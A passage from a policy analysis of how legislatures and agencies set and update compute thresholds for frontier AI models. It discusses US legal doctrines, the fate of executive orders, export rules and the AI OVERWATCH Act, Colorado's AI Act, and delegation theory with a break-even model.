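Suppose a bill requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and admit outside testers. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its drafters are considering three ways to handle updates:

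- Silent clause: the bill contains nothing about updating the definition.
- Limited clause: the Secretary of Commerce may by rule set the number anywhere from 10^25 to 10^27, so that it covers the models most likely to enable attacks with mass casualties.
- Open clause: the Secretary may by rule redefine "frontier model".

Two years later, the Secretary wants to cover more models. The table shows the likely result under each doctrine. The last two rows assume that a state had passed the same bill but gave the Secretary's role to a state agency.

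| Doctrine | Silent clause | Limited clause | Open clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loper Bright* | Secretary loses, because the number is unambiguous | Secretary wins with a number in range and good reasons | Secretary wins with a reasonable definition and good reasons |
| Major questions | Secretary has no authority to point to | Little risk | Serious risk if the change is large and unexpected |
| Nondelegation | No issue | Very little risk | Some risk, depending on the rest of the bill |
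| *Chadha* | Congress must pass a law to change the number | Congress must pass a law to cancel an update | Congress must pass a law to cancel an update |
| California's test | Valid | Valid | Doubtful without a stated purpose |
| Florida's test | Valid | Probably valid | Probably invalid |

The result for the silent clause depends on the bill using a number. If the bill instead covered "the most capable models", the Secretary could publish a compute figure as guidance, but a judge would decide independently whether a given model qualified.

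The limited clause is the safest way to delegate, but, like SB 1047, it would let officials change only the amount of compute. The open clause would let the Secretary switch to a capability test, at a greater risk of losing in court. Drafters could reduce that risk by adding the limited clause's statement of purpose and expressly permitting definitions based on capabilities.

### Do these doctrines force Congress to write the details?

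Justice Elena Kagan has argued that the Court is making flexible laws harder to write. In her *West Virginia* dissent, as *Legal Considerations* recounts, she explained that Congress had worded the Clean Air Act broadly because it knew that science and circumstances would change. In *Loper Bright*, she warned that courts would play "a commanding role" in deciding which rules constrain AI. On this view, Congress must either spell out in advance each power an agency might need or write the details itself. Agencies may also regulate more timidly because they expect to lose in court.

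The opposing view is that careful drafting avoids most of the trouble. *Loper Bright* left express delegations intact, and *Consumers' Research* approved a definition that changes with technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* notes that courts will still apply a deferential standard when reviewing policy choices that Congress has delegated, but that the decision's effect on how Congress legislates is not yet known. Supporters of the major questions doctrine also see the extra drafting as a benefit because it makes elected legislators decide how much power to delegate.

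The case for careful drafting is stronger for a compute threshold, because Congress already knows the number will need to change and can authorise changes in a sentence or two. Kagan's objection has more force when a breakthrough makes compute the wrong measure, because legislators can't easily give clear permission for a test nobody has thought of.

An explicit clause also makes the transfer of power obvious to its opponents, who may have the votes to remove it. California's legislators removed the Attorney General's updating power from SB 53, even though the state's delegation test would probably have allowed it.

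## Which survives a change of government better, a statute or a rule?

A statute is usually harder to reverse than an ordinary agency rule, and a rule is usually harder to reverse than an executive order, which a new president can end on the first day in office. American AI measures since 2023 have mostly followed this pattern, with two large exceptions. Officials dropped an export rule almost as easily as an order, and Colorado's legislature replaced an AI statute before it took effect, while the governor who had signed it was still in office.

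| Measure | What it set | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, for reports to the government | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce Department reporting rule | 10^26, for quarterly reports | Proposed September 2024, never finished |
| AI Diffusion Framework (agency rule) | 10^26, for exports of model weights | Issued January 2025, withdrawn May 2025 |
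| Chip export thresholds (agency rule) | Processing score of 4,800 | Same score since October 2022, but some licences easier to get from January 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act (statute) | Definition of "high-risk" AI | Signed May 2024, postponed August 2025, replaced May 2026 |
| California's SB 53 (statute) | 10^26, for safety duties | In force since January 2026 |

Donald Trump's return to office explains the outcomes in the first four rows, so they are closer to one test than to four. SB 53 has not yet been tested under a hostile state government, since Governor-elect Becerra belongs to the same party as Newsom.

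### An order ends with a signature

President Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required companies that were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, to tell the government about their plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry.

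In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter and kept the 10^26 figure, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Trump did not have to consult anyone or wait before rescinding the order, and on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he did so through another order that cancelled a long list of Biden's measures.

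The threshold lasted just under 15 months, and no model released in that time passed it. Grok 3, the first model to pass it, came out a month after the revocation. The duty still had some effect, because it applied to companies' plans as well as to finished models.

If the Commerce Department had finished its rule, revoking the order would not have repealed the rule, because the rule's legal force would have come from the Defense Production Act. But the new Congress could have cancelled it quickly. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both houses can cancel a recent rule by simple majority, with no filibuster in the Senate. The agency then may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a later law allows it. A new Congress can also cancel rules from roughly the last five months of the previous one. Congress cancelled 16 rules under the act in 2017 and 2018. An agency that wants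 its threshold to last therefore has to finish it well before an election.

Parts of Biden's policy came back under Trump. An executive order of June 2026 again singles out the most advanced models, though it relies on a voluntary framework for developers. According to the Federal Register text, the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" through a classified benchmarking process. The public might never find out if a later director raised that threshold until it covered no models.

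### The Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion a week before leaving office. Most of the rule limited how many advanced chips each country could buy. It also required a licence to export the weights, or internal numbers, of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A closed model is one whose developer keeps its weights private. A closed model above the threshold was exempt if a more powerful model was already openly available.

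Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime. The formal notice was to follow, so the rule lost its effect while its text was still in the regulations.

The department could move this fast because of the exemption for export rules that had also let it revise its chip thresholds quickly. Biden's officials had used the same exemption to issue the framework without proposing it first, but the exemption also left the framework with little protection against their successors.

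### What an agency must explain before it repeals a rule

Most agencies have to work harder to repeal a rule. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with model year 1982. In 1981, under President Reagan, the department repealed the requirement before it took effect. It doubted that the rule would save many lives, because carmakers planned to use automatic belts in almost all their cars and owners would be able to detach them permanently.

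Insurance companies sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary because the department had not considered solving the problem of detachable belts by requiring airbags. The Court applied the same test to repealing a rule as to issuing one, so an agency must examine the evidence and explain how it supports the decision. Four justices added that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reconsider its rules. *FCC v. Fox* (2009) made reversals somewhat easier by holding that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one, though it must still admit that it is changing course and give good reasons.

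Winning the case did not restore the original rule on its original schedule. In 1984 the department issued a new version that began with model year 1987 and would have lapsed if enough states had required people to wear seat belts. Congress required airbags by statute in 1991.

A compute threshold set by an ordinary rule would have similar protection. Suppose a new administration wanted to raise a domestic threshold from 10^26 to 10^28. Opponents would cite Kaplan's disclosure that models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier, and a court could strike down the change if the agency ignored that evidence. The agency could try again with a fuller explanation, such as evidence that the reports were expensive and gave officials little information. The requirement to explain the change therefore delays it and forces the government to justify it publicly.

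It also works only if someone can sue. The insurers could, because they paid for injuries in crashes, but few people could show a comparable loss from a higher AI threshold.

Courts have often blocked hasty repeals. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a New York University think tank that often supports environmental rules in court, tracked lawsuits over agency actions in Trump's first term. The administration lost, or withdrew the action after being sued, in nearly 80 percent of the cases. Earlier administrations had typically won about 70 percent of challenges to their rules. Some losses came from shortcuts. In 2017, for instance, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to suspend limits on methane leaks for 90 days while it reconsidered them, and a federal appeals court blocked the suspension.

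A rule is less safe than these figures suggest. The tracker covered many kinds of decision, including new immigration policies, and opponents presumably chose to sue where the government's case was weak. A court victory can also be short-lived. In July 2020 a judge in California threw out the repeal of a rule on gas wasted on public land, and in October a judge in Wyoming threw out most of the rule itself.

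### How chip policy changed without a new threshold

The Commerce Department still requires a licence to sell China a data-centre chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more, but its treatment of applications has changed since 2025. According to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), the administration announced a ban in April 2025 on selling the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall below the thresholds, and reversed it within a few months. That December, it announced that it would allow sales of the far more powerful H200 and a comparable chip from AMD.

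A January 2026 rule put this into effect. The department used to presume it would refuse licences for such chips, and it now reviews each application individually. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the licensing threshold. The rule limits shipments of each chip to half its US sales, but Khawam calculates that even this limit would let China acquire nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

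David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the change by arguing that the United States would keep more influence if Chinese AI ran on American chips. Critics replied that nobody could verify where the chips went once they were in China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that China's government discouraged its companies from buying the chips, and that Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed H200s by December 2026. Sales therefore fell short of what the looser policy allowed.

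### The bills that would write chip limits into statute

Congress responded with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would take some of these decisions away from the president. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April by the Republican Jim Banks, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four other senators, divides data-centre chips into two groups:

- "Covered" chips score at least 4,800, or score less but have high performance density or fast data connections. The Commerce Department would have to send Congress each proposed licence for China, Russia and other listed countries at least 30 days before approving it.
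- "Restricted" chips score at least 21,000, or have very high density. The department would have to refuse every licence to sell them to those countries.

A chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 would also be restricted if it scored 4,800 or met one of the lower combinations of score and density. The H200 is older, so it would only be covered, but a new chip with the same score would be banned. This is meant to stop companies from designing another H20 to fit just under the higher limit.

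The bill would cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Secretary sent Congress a national AI strategy. The department could not change the numbers for 24 months after that. To change them later, it would need to find that the change had no adverse effect on national security, consult Congress, update the strategy and win a majority vote of an interagency committee. The committee offers limited protection against a determined president, because its members work for agencies that answer to the White House.

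The bill also fixes the formula for the scores as it stood on 1 January 2026, so officials could not weaken the limits by calculating the scores differently. But they could apparently strengthen the limits at any time, because the definition of a covered chip includes anything on certain entries of the department's own control list, and the bill does not tie those entries to a date.

Earlier and later versions differ mainly in how long they lock the numbers. The December 2025 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), had no restricted group and would have allowed updates by a simple committee vote after 18 months. By June 2026 its sponsor, Representative Brian Mast, had adopted the 24-month lock and the extra conditions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Faisal describes the compromise reached by December as a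 ban of at least 18 months on chips of the Blackwell generation, the one after the H200. If an 18-month ban began in January 2027, it would end in July 2028, while Trump was still president. A 24-month lock would have lasted almost until the end of his term.

Under Mast's amendment, Congress could stop an individual sale of covered chips by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto. Khawam points out that Congress has had the same power over arms sales for 50 years and has introduced about 300 such resolutions, none of which blocked a sale. The outright ban on restricted chips would constrain a president much more.

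Khawam objects mainly to that ban, which reflects one assessment of the threat and could persist through inertia after the reasons for it had gone. Congress has made this mistake with exports before. The defence act for fiscal year 1999 classified commercial satellites as weapons, and Congress did not let the president reclassify them until 2013. A processing score of 4,800 could look just as dated by 2030, since Nvidia's A100 exceeded it in 2020.

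In September 2026, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Sacks had publicly agreed with a post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority. China's government denounced the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

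The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, and in July Senator Banks got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Defence bills are hard to stop. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, and overrode Trump's veto of one in January 2021. But a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, failed by the same route a year earlier, when the White House and Nvidia persuaded negotiators to drop it.

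Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December 2026. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. The negotiators expected to publish the final bill within days, but both houses would still have to pass it.

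The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry a mechanism for detecting smuggling, but would let the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that gives the department a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that are feasible "on such date of enactment". On a plain reading, that wording could limit the requirement to the tracking methods of 2026, even if better ones appeared.

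### Colorado replaced its law before it took effect

To repeal a federal statute, its opponents need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses. These hurdles slow reversal but do not prevent it, as the 2018 change to the bank threshold showed. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010), a study of federal domestic programmes created from 1971 to 2003, found that Congress was more likely to end or cut a programme if a Congress with a different partisan make-up had created it.

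Most state legislatures have no 60-vote hurdle, and Democrats controlled Colorado's government throughout the life of its AI Act. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. The act required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It defined these as systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and it did not use a compute threshold.

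Technology companies and other businesses objected to the cost and vagueness of these duties. A bill to narrow the act failed in May 2025. In August, at a special session called mainly to deal with a budget shortfall, legislators could not agree on new wording and postponed the act to 30 June 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

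In May 2026 legislators replaced the act with a narrower one, which Polis also signed. The new act takes effect in January 2027 and drops the duty of reasonable care and the required impact assessments. Its remaining duties are mainly to tell people when automated systems affect important decisions, explain unfavourable results and offer human review.

Opponents had two years to organise between the act's passage and its application, when nobody had yet benefited from it. EU legislators likewise amended their AI Act in 2026 to postpone duties that were about to begin. SB 53 was less vulnerable to this because it took effect three months after Newsom signed it.

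### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can also override a state statute. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. Budget bills are exempt from the Senate's 60-vote requirement, so the ban needed only a simple majority. The Senate first turned it into a condition on federal funding and then, in July, voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried to add an override to that year's defence bill and failed again.

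Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws, and criticised Colorado's act by name. The order could not repeal any state's statute, and it did not stop states from passing new ones. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

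In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a federal law that would displace many state rules. By early December Congress had not passed one. Such a law could remove the thresholds of California, New York and Illinois together, even if all three states still supported them. Their 10^26 figures have survived so far because Congress could not agree on an override.

### When the number survives but its effect does not

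A president can also decline to enforce a statute. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Trump took office the day after the deadline and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. He repeatedly extended that instruction until a deal closed a year later. The app stayed available even though the statute was unchanged and still in force. California's threshold is safer from a president in this respect, because the state's attorney general enforces it.

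A fixed compute threshold can lose its effect even if every official enforces it faithfully. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly efficiency gain. At that rate, a model of a given capability would need about 1,300 times less compute after a four-year presidential term, so leaving the threshold unchanged would exempt it as effectively as raising the threshold 1,300-fold would have without the gain. A government that wanted to weaken the law could therefore block amendments and wait, without repealing anything. The procedural hurdles that protect a statute from repeal would also make amendments easier to block.

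## When does theory favour delegation?

The main theories favour delegation when a number will need frequent changes, the legislature is slow to make them, and the agency shares the legislature's aims. They favour fixing the number in statute when a hostile government may later control the agency. Most of these theories are meant to explain what legislators do, so a correct prediction doesn't show that legislators chose well.

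### Deciding in advance or case by case

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of settling a law's details before and after people act. Kaplow calls a law a "rule" if the government settles its content in advance, as with a speed limit of 60 miles per hour. A ban on driving "too fast for the conditions" is a "standard", because a court decides what it means after someone has driven. (Both words have different meanings here from "agency rule" and "technical standard".)

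Writing a rule takes more work than writing a standard, because someone has to research the right number first. But a standard is harder to follow and enforce, because each company must guess how it applies and each dispute needs a fresh decision. The more often a question will come up, the stronger the case for settling it in advance.

Suppose it costs $6 million to research a precise compute threshold and $300,000 to decide whether one model fits a vague definition. The threshold pays for itself after 20 models. Kumar and Manning expected about 15 new models a year near the frontier, so breaking even would take 16 months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the threshold would by then be out of date by a factor of about ten. Rapid change therefore weakens the case for a precise number, because the research cost is spread over fewer models.

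Kaplow also separates the timing of a decision from its complexity. A rule can cover the wrong cases because it is simple, and a more complicated rule might avoid that. Executive Order 14110, for example, set a separate threshold for models trained on biological data.

Kaplow's article is theoretical and does not test its predictions on a sample of laws. It addresses when to decide, and only indirectly who should decide. A number is settled in advance whether it is in a statute or an agency's regulation. By Kaplow's reasoning, delegation helps if an agency can research and revise the number more cheaply than a legislature can.

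### When the executive shares the legislature's aims

In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) treat delegation as a choice between two flawed ways of making policy. If legislators write the details themselves, they depend on committees, whose members may lack information or trade favours to benefit their districts. If they delegate, officials may pursue their own aims. Legislators should therefore delegate more when a subject is complex and uncertain, and less when they disagree with the president.

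An agency that disagrees with legislators may move policy away from what they agreed, which political scientists call bureaucratic drift. Suppose the House of Representatives wants a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, the Senate wants 3 × 10^25 and the president wants 10^27. They compromise on 10^26 and let an agency update it. If the agency's head agrees with the president, the agency can raise the threshold to 10^27. Both houses would prefer the old number, but the president can veto a bill to restore it. Legislators who foresee this will keep control of the number or limit how far the agency may move it.

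In their book *Delegating Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran tested the theory on more than 250 major US laws from 1947 to 1992. They measured how many of each law's provisions gave power to the executive, and how tightly deadlines, reporting duties and other procedures limited that power. Congress gave the executive less discretion when the other party held the presidency, and more on technically complex subjects.

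Lavertu (2013) examined significant laws from the same period and found that public attention predicted delegation far better than political division did. By one measure, laws on subjects that usually get little attention contained 48 percent more delegating provisions than laws on prominent subjects.

California's SB 53 fits Lavertu's finding better than the theory of shared aims. Democrats held the governorship, the attorney general's office and both houses of the Legislature, yet legislators removed the Attorney General's power to update a definition. AI was already prominent, and companies were lobbying over the bill. This is only one case, but if Lavertu is right, legislators will delegate less as AI becomes more politically important, even though the technical argument for delegation stays the same.

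### What makes a statute more detailed

Huber and Shipan, in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), extend the theory to other political systems. They expect legislators to write more detailed laws when four conditions hold:

- the legislators distrust the agency
- they have enough time and staff to write the details
- the two chambers agree with each other
- they cannot count on another check, such as a power to veto the agency's rules

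Huber and Shipan's main American test used state laws on managed care for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Many states passed such laws at about the same time, in the mid-1990s, which made the laws comparable. Idaho passed a short, general law that authorised an agency to act, while Texas passed a much longer and more specific one. Huber and Shipan measured detail by length and found that states' politics and institutions significantly affected the length of their laws.

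The fourth condition may help explain why the EU delegated its compute threshold. The European Parliament and the Council can each block a change to the threshold, so they had less need to fix it in the AI Act. The US Congress lost that kind of veto in *Chadha*, which gives it a stronger reason to write limits into statute.

A detailed law can still delegate a great deal. *Legislating for Litigation*, a study of federal regulatory laws from 1947 to 2008, found that Congress wrote provisions that relied heavily on private lawsuits in about twice as much detail as other provisions, but was also much more likely to give an agency rulemaking power over them. Length is therefore a doubtful measure of how much a statute delegates. Farhang (2021), in *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization*, looked at the content of laws as well as their length and found that polarisation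 and divided government led Congress to write more detail and put tighter limits on agencies.

These studies may provide little evidence about obscure technical numbers. Shaffer (2021) points out that researchers usually have to code statutes by hand, so they concentrate on one policy area or on famous laws.

They also explain why legislators write detailed laws, but not whether the detail does any good. In *More Laws, More Growth?*, Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2020) analysed US state laws from 1965 to 2012 by computer and estimated that more detailed legislation increased economic growth, with a larger effect when economic policy was more uncertain. This is some evidence against the view that uncertainty always favours delegation. But the benefit came from contingent clauses, which specify what happens if a given condition arises, and a bare number such as 10^26 is not a contingent clause.

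### Tying a successor's hands

A legislature that trusts today's agency may not trust the officials who run it after the next election. In a 1989 chapter of Chubb and Peterson's *Can the Government Govern?*, the political scientist Terry Moe argued that interest groups that win a political fight know their opponents may later control the agency they have created, so they protect their victory by writing detailed laws, limiting political appointees and giving courts a larger role.

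The protection makes the agency less effective. According to Wikisum's *Moe* reading notes, the winners choose designs they "would never favor on technical grounds alone". Their opponents also demand procedures that slow the agency down, in return for compromising. Moe's examples include OSHA, where unions worried about later governments got rigid duties written into the statute, and businesses got the agency's responsibilities split among several bodies. This may be partly why OSHA takes so long to update its limits.

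Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), adds that a law is easier to protect than to pass. Creating an agency takes a strong coalition, but a weaker one can block later changes because a bill can fail at so many stages of American lawmaking. The strategy works less well where one party can pass a new law quickly, as in many parliamentary systems. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* provides some evidence that such protection lasts, finding that US agencies insulated from presidential control tended to survive longer than others.

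De Figueiredo objects in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001) that Moe relied too much on groups that rarely win. Environmentalists and consumer advocates expected to lose power soon, so they had good reason to accept a clumsy agency if it would last. A group that often wins would be hampered by that clumsiness every time it held office.

De Figueiredo modelled the problem as a repeated game between two groups. Whichever group wins an election keeps its own programme and decides whether to remove its rival's. A group's payoff is 1 if only its own programme exists, 0 if only its rival's does, and β if both do. If either group removes the other's programme, both retaliate from then on.

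Let δ be the value of next year's payoff relative to this year's, and γ the group's chance of winning each election. Tolerating the rival's programme yields β every year. Removing it yields 1 this year and an average of γ in each later year, so tolerance is worthwhile if β is at least 1 − δ + δγ. With δ at 0.9, a group that wins half the time will tolerate its rival's programme if β is at least 0.55. A group that wins 80 percent of the time has less to fear from retaliation, so it will tolerate the programme only if β is at least 0.82.

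Close elections can therefore make both sides more willing to leave each other's programmes alone, whereas Moe expected uncertainty to make them more defensive. When one side usually wins, de Figueiredo predicts that only the weaker side will insulate its programmes. The two disagree partly because they define uncertainty differently. De Figueiredo treats an even contest as the most uncertain, and concedes that Moe's conclusion holds if "uncertainty" means a low chance of winning.

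For AI law, this suggests that supporters of strict rules should fix the numbers in statute if they expect to hold power only briefly. If they expect to share power with their opponents for decades, a flexible number may serve them better, provided that both sides prefer a stable law to repeated reversals.

### A break-even calculation

The following simple model is only an illustration of how staleness and reversal trade off. Suppose the yearly cost to society of an outdated number rises by *s* for each year since its last update. If the legislature has a chance *a* of updating the number in any year, the last update was on average 1/*a* years ago, and the average yearly cost is *s*/*a*. With a one-in-eight chance, that average is eight years rather than four, because long gaps between updates take up more of the time. If a willing agency has a yearly chance *b* of updating the number, the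 average yearly cost is *s*/*b*.

For a share *q* of the time, however, a hostile agency disables the rule, at a yearly cost of *L*. Delegation is cheaper if:

(1 − *q*)*s*/*b* + *qL* < *s*/*a*

If *s* is 1, *a* is 1/8, *b* is 1/2 and *q* is 0.3, the annual harm is 8 under the statute and 0.7 × 2 + 0.3*L*, or 1.4 + 0.3*L*, under delegation. Delegation is therefore better as long as *L* is below 22, meaning that a year without a working rule does less harm than a year with a rule that is 22 years out of date.

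The table shows how this limit on *L* changes with the agency's speed and the share of time it is hostile.

| Willing agency updates about every | Hostile 10% of the time | Hostile 30% | Hostile 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 71 | 24 | 15 |
| 2 years | 62 | 22 | 14 |
| 4 years | 44 | 17 | 12 |
| 8 years | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Once an agency is fairly quick, making it quicker helps little. Updating every year instead of every two years raises the limit in the middle column only from 22 to 24, while cutting the hostile share from 30 to 10 percent raises it to 62. If the agency is as slow as the legislature, delegation is better only if disabling the rule is less harmful than leaving it eight years out of date. Many US agencies have been about that slow, so the value chosen for *b* matters a great deal.

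The choice also depends on how quickly the parameter goes out of date. If better algorithms make a compute threshold almost useless within five years, the loss from disabling it is only about five times *s*, and delegation is better throughout the table. The UK's 14-day limit on embryo research hardly went out of date for decades, so *s* was tiny compared with the harm from losing the limit, and a statute was the better choice.

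The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- A later legislature might repeal the statute. If that disabled the rule 10 percent of the time, the limit on *L* in the main example would rise from 22 to 29.
- A willing agency might overreach, for example by covering harmless models. If that cost 2 a year while the agency was willing, the limit would fall to about 17.
- Developers value certainty when they plan training runs. If each update cost them 4, the limit would fall to 19, because the agency makes more updates.

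The harm from staleness is also bounded if the rule's only problem is that it misses models, because an outdated rule that covers nothing is no worse than a disabled one. Capping the harm at *L* lowers the limit only slightly, to about 20.

### The argument from democracy

Critics argue that elected legislators should make the important choices, even if delegating them takes less effort. Congress now makes much of its policy by giving agencies broad power to write rules, and Walters and Ash (2023) examine the common charge that this amounts to abdication. The legal scholar David Schoenbrod, whom Epstein and O'Halloran quote, argues that delegation "severs the link between the legislator's vote and the law". A legislator could vote for an AI safety law, take the credit, and blame the agency when its threshold burdened a local company. The political scientist Theodore Lowi feared that organised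 interests would then capture the agency out of public view.

But interest groups can capture a legislature as well. The Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 set tariffs in precise numbers, which Congress largely let the protected industries work out. Four years later, Congress gave the president power to change tariffs it had set by statute. SB 53 is a milder example of capture, in which legislators weakened the bill under industry pressure.

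Epstein and O'Halloran also argue that Congress keeps control when it delegates. Legislators can wait for affected groups to complain about an agency, which political scientists call "fire alarm" oversight. If officials comply because they fear punishment, Congress rarely needs to intervene, so the absence of visible oversight does not prove that Congress lacks control.

Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators rely on affected parties to report problems, is less reliable for a compute threshold. A company that the law wrongly covers will complain, but nobody may notice a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

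### The argument from expertise

Agencies can hire specialists, obtain confidential data and work on one subject for years, while legislators have to deal with many subjects. But delegating reduces legislators' control. According to Wikisum's summary of a 1995 article by the political scientist Kathleen Bawn, giving an agency more independence may lead to a better policy and leave legislators less uncertain about whether it will work, but more uncertain about what the agency will do.

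One objection to delegation is that AI companies have most of the expertise, so an agency that relies on them for information might set the threshold they prefer. This is a serious problem, but a legislature depends on the same companies and usually has fewer staff to check what they tell it. Governments can also build their own expertise, as the UK AI Security Institute has done by testing unreleased models.

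Legislators can also get expert advice and still make the decision themselves, as California's did in SB 53. This suits choices that mix technical and political questions. Specialists can estimate how many models a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept to spare small companies the cost of complying. But a busy legislature can ignore the advice, and the threshold then goes out of date.

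The expertise argument also assumes that the agency has experts, but the AI Act's scientific panel had no members for almost two years.

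## Can a law rely on an outside technical standard instead?

A law can cite a technical standard written outside the legislature. This can keep requirements current without new legislation, as it has with the American toy safety standard. It has worked less well for AI so far. European standards bodies were so late with the AI Act's standards that legislators postponed the duties that depended on them. American states have cited outside standards without requiring anyone to follow them, and no mature standard covers the dangers that frontier AI laws are meant to address.

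### Static and dynamic references

A law can give an outside document legal force by citing it, which is called incorporation by reference. A city might require new wiring to meet the National Electrical Code instead of writing its own wiring rules. A static reference names one edition, and later editions have no legal effect until someone changes the law. A dynamic reference covers whichever edition is current, so the body that writes the document can change what the law requires.

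A static reference can go out of date just as a number in a statute can, as OSHA's 1971 workplace limits did.

A dynamic reference avoids that problem but gives power to unelected people. A 1996 Pennsylvania law let employers limit an injured worker's benefits if a doctor rated the worker's impairment below 50 percent. The doctor had to use "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association. That was the fourth edition in 1996 and the sixth by 2011, when a doctor rated Mary Ann Protz's injured knee.

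In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck the provision down because it let the association rewrite the formula however it liked, with no policy to follow and no legislative check on the result. In 2018, the legislature passed a replacement that named the sixth edition and lowered the cut-off to 35 percent. This changed the reference from dynamic to static, so a seventh edition will not affect benefits unless the legislature amends the law.

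### What US law allows

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. A consensus standard comes from a body that is open to everyone with an interest in the subject, keeps any one group from dominating, hears appeals and decides by general agreement. The policy saves agencies work and spares companies from meeting separate government and industry standards for the same product.

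Agencies can normally use only static references. To cite a standard in a rule, an agency needs approval from the Director of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the approval covers only one edition of the standard. To adopt the next edition, the agency has to amend its rule. Congress doesn't need this approval and can write a dynamic reference into a statute.

A statute that relied on an outside technical standard could still be unconstitutional. Courts are more suspicious of laws that give power to private bodies than of laws that give it to agencies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the larger coal producers and a majority of miners could set hours and wages for everyone else in the industry.

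A law may still rely heavily on a private body if a public agency makes the final decisions. In *Consumers' Research*, the challengers also objected that the Federal Communications Commission relied on a private company to project the cost of its subsidies. The Supreme Court rejected this objection because the company only advised and the commission made the decisions. By contrast, in 2022 the Fifth Circuit struck down a law that let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing. The Federal Trade Commission had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. Within weeks, Congress amended the law to let the commission change the rules itself.

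### How the toy safety standard updates itself

ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a toy safety standard, F963, that covers hazards such as small parts, magnets, loud noises and toxic metals. Toy makers, retailers, testing laboratories and consumer advocates write it together, and staff from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator, take part in the meetings.

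The standard was voluntary until Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, a year after Mattel and other companies had recalled millions of toys because of lead paint and loose magnets. The act made the 2007 edition compulsory from February 2009. It also set out what happens when ASTM revises the standard:

1. ASTM notifies the commission of the revision.
2. The commission has 90 days to reject all or part of it, on the grounds that it does not improve safety.
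3. If the commission rejects the revision, the existing standard stays in force. Otherwise the revision becomes compulsory 180 days after the notice.

ASTM notified the commission of its 2023 edition that October, and the new requirements took effect on 20 April 2024. They changed the rules on noise, access to batteries, toys that fire projectiles and materials that expand when swallowed. This was the fifth revision to take effect in 15 years. The commission has also used its power to object. When the 2008 edition dropped the requirements for toy chests, whose lids can fall on a child's neck, the commission kept the old requirements in force.

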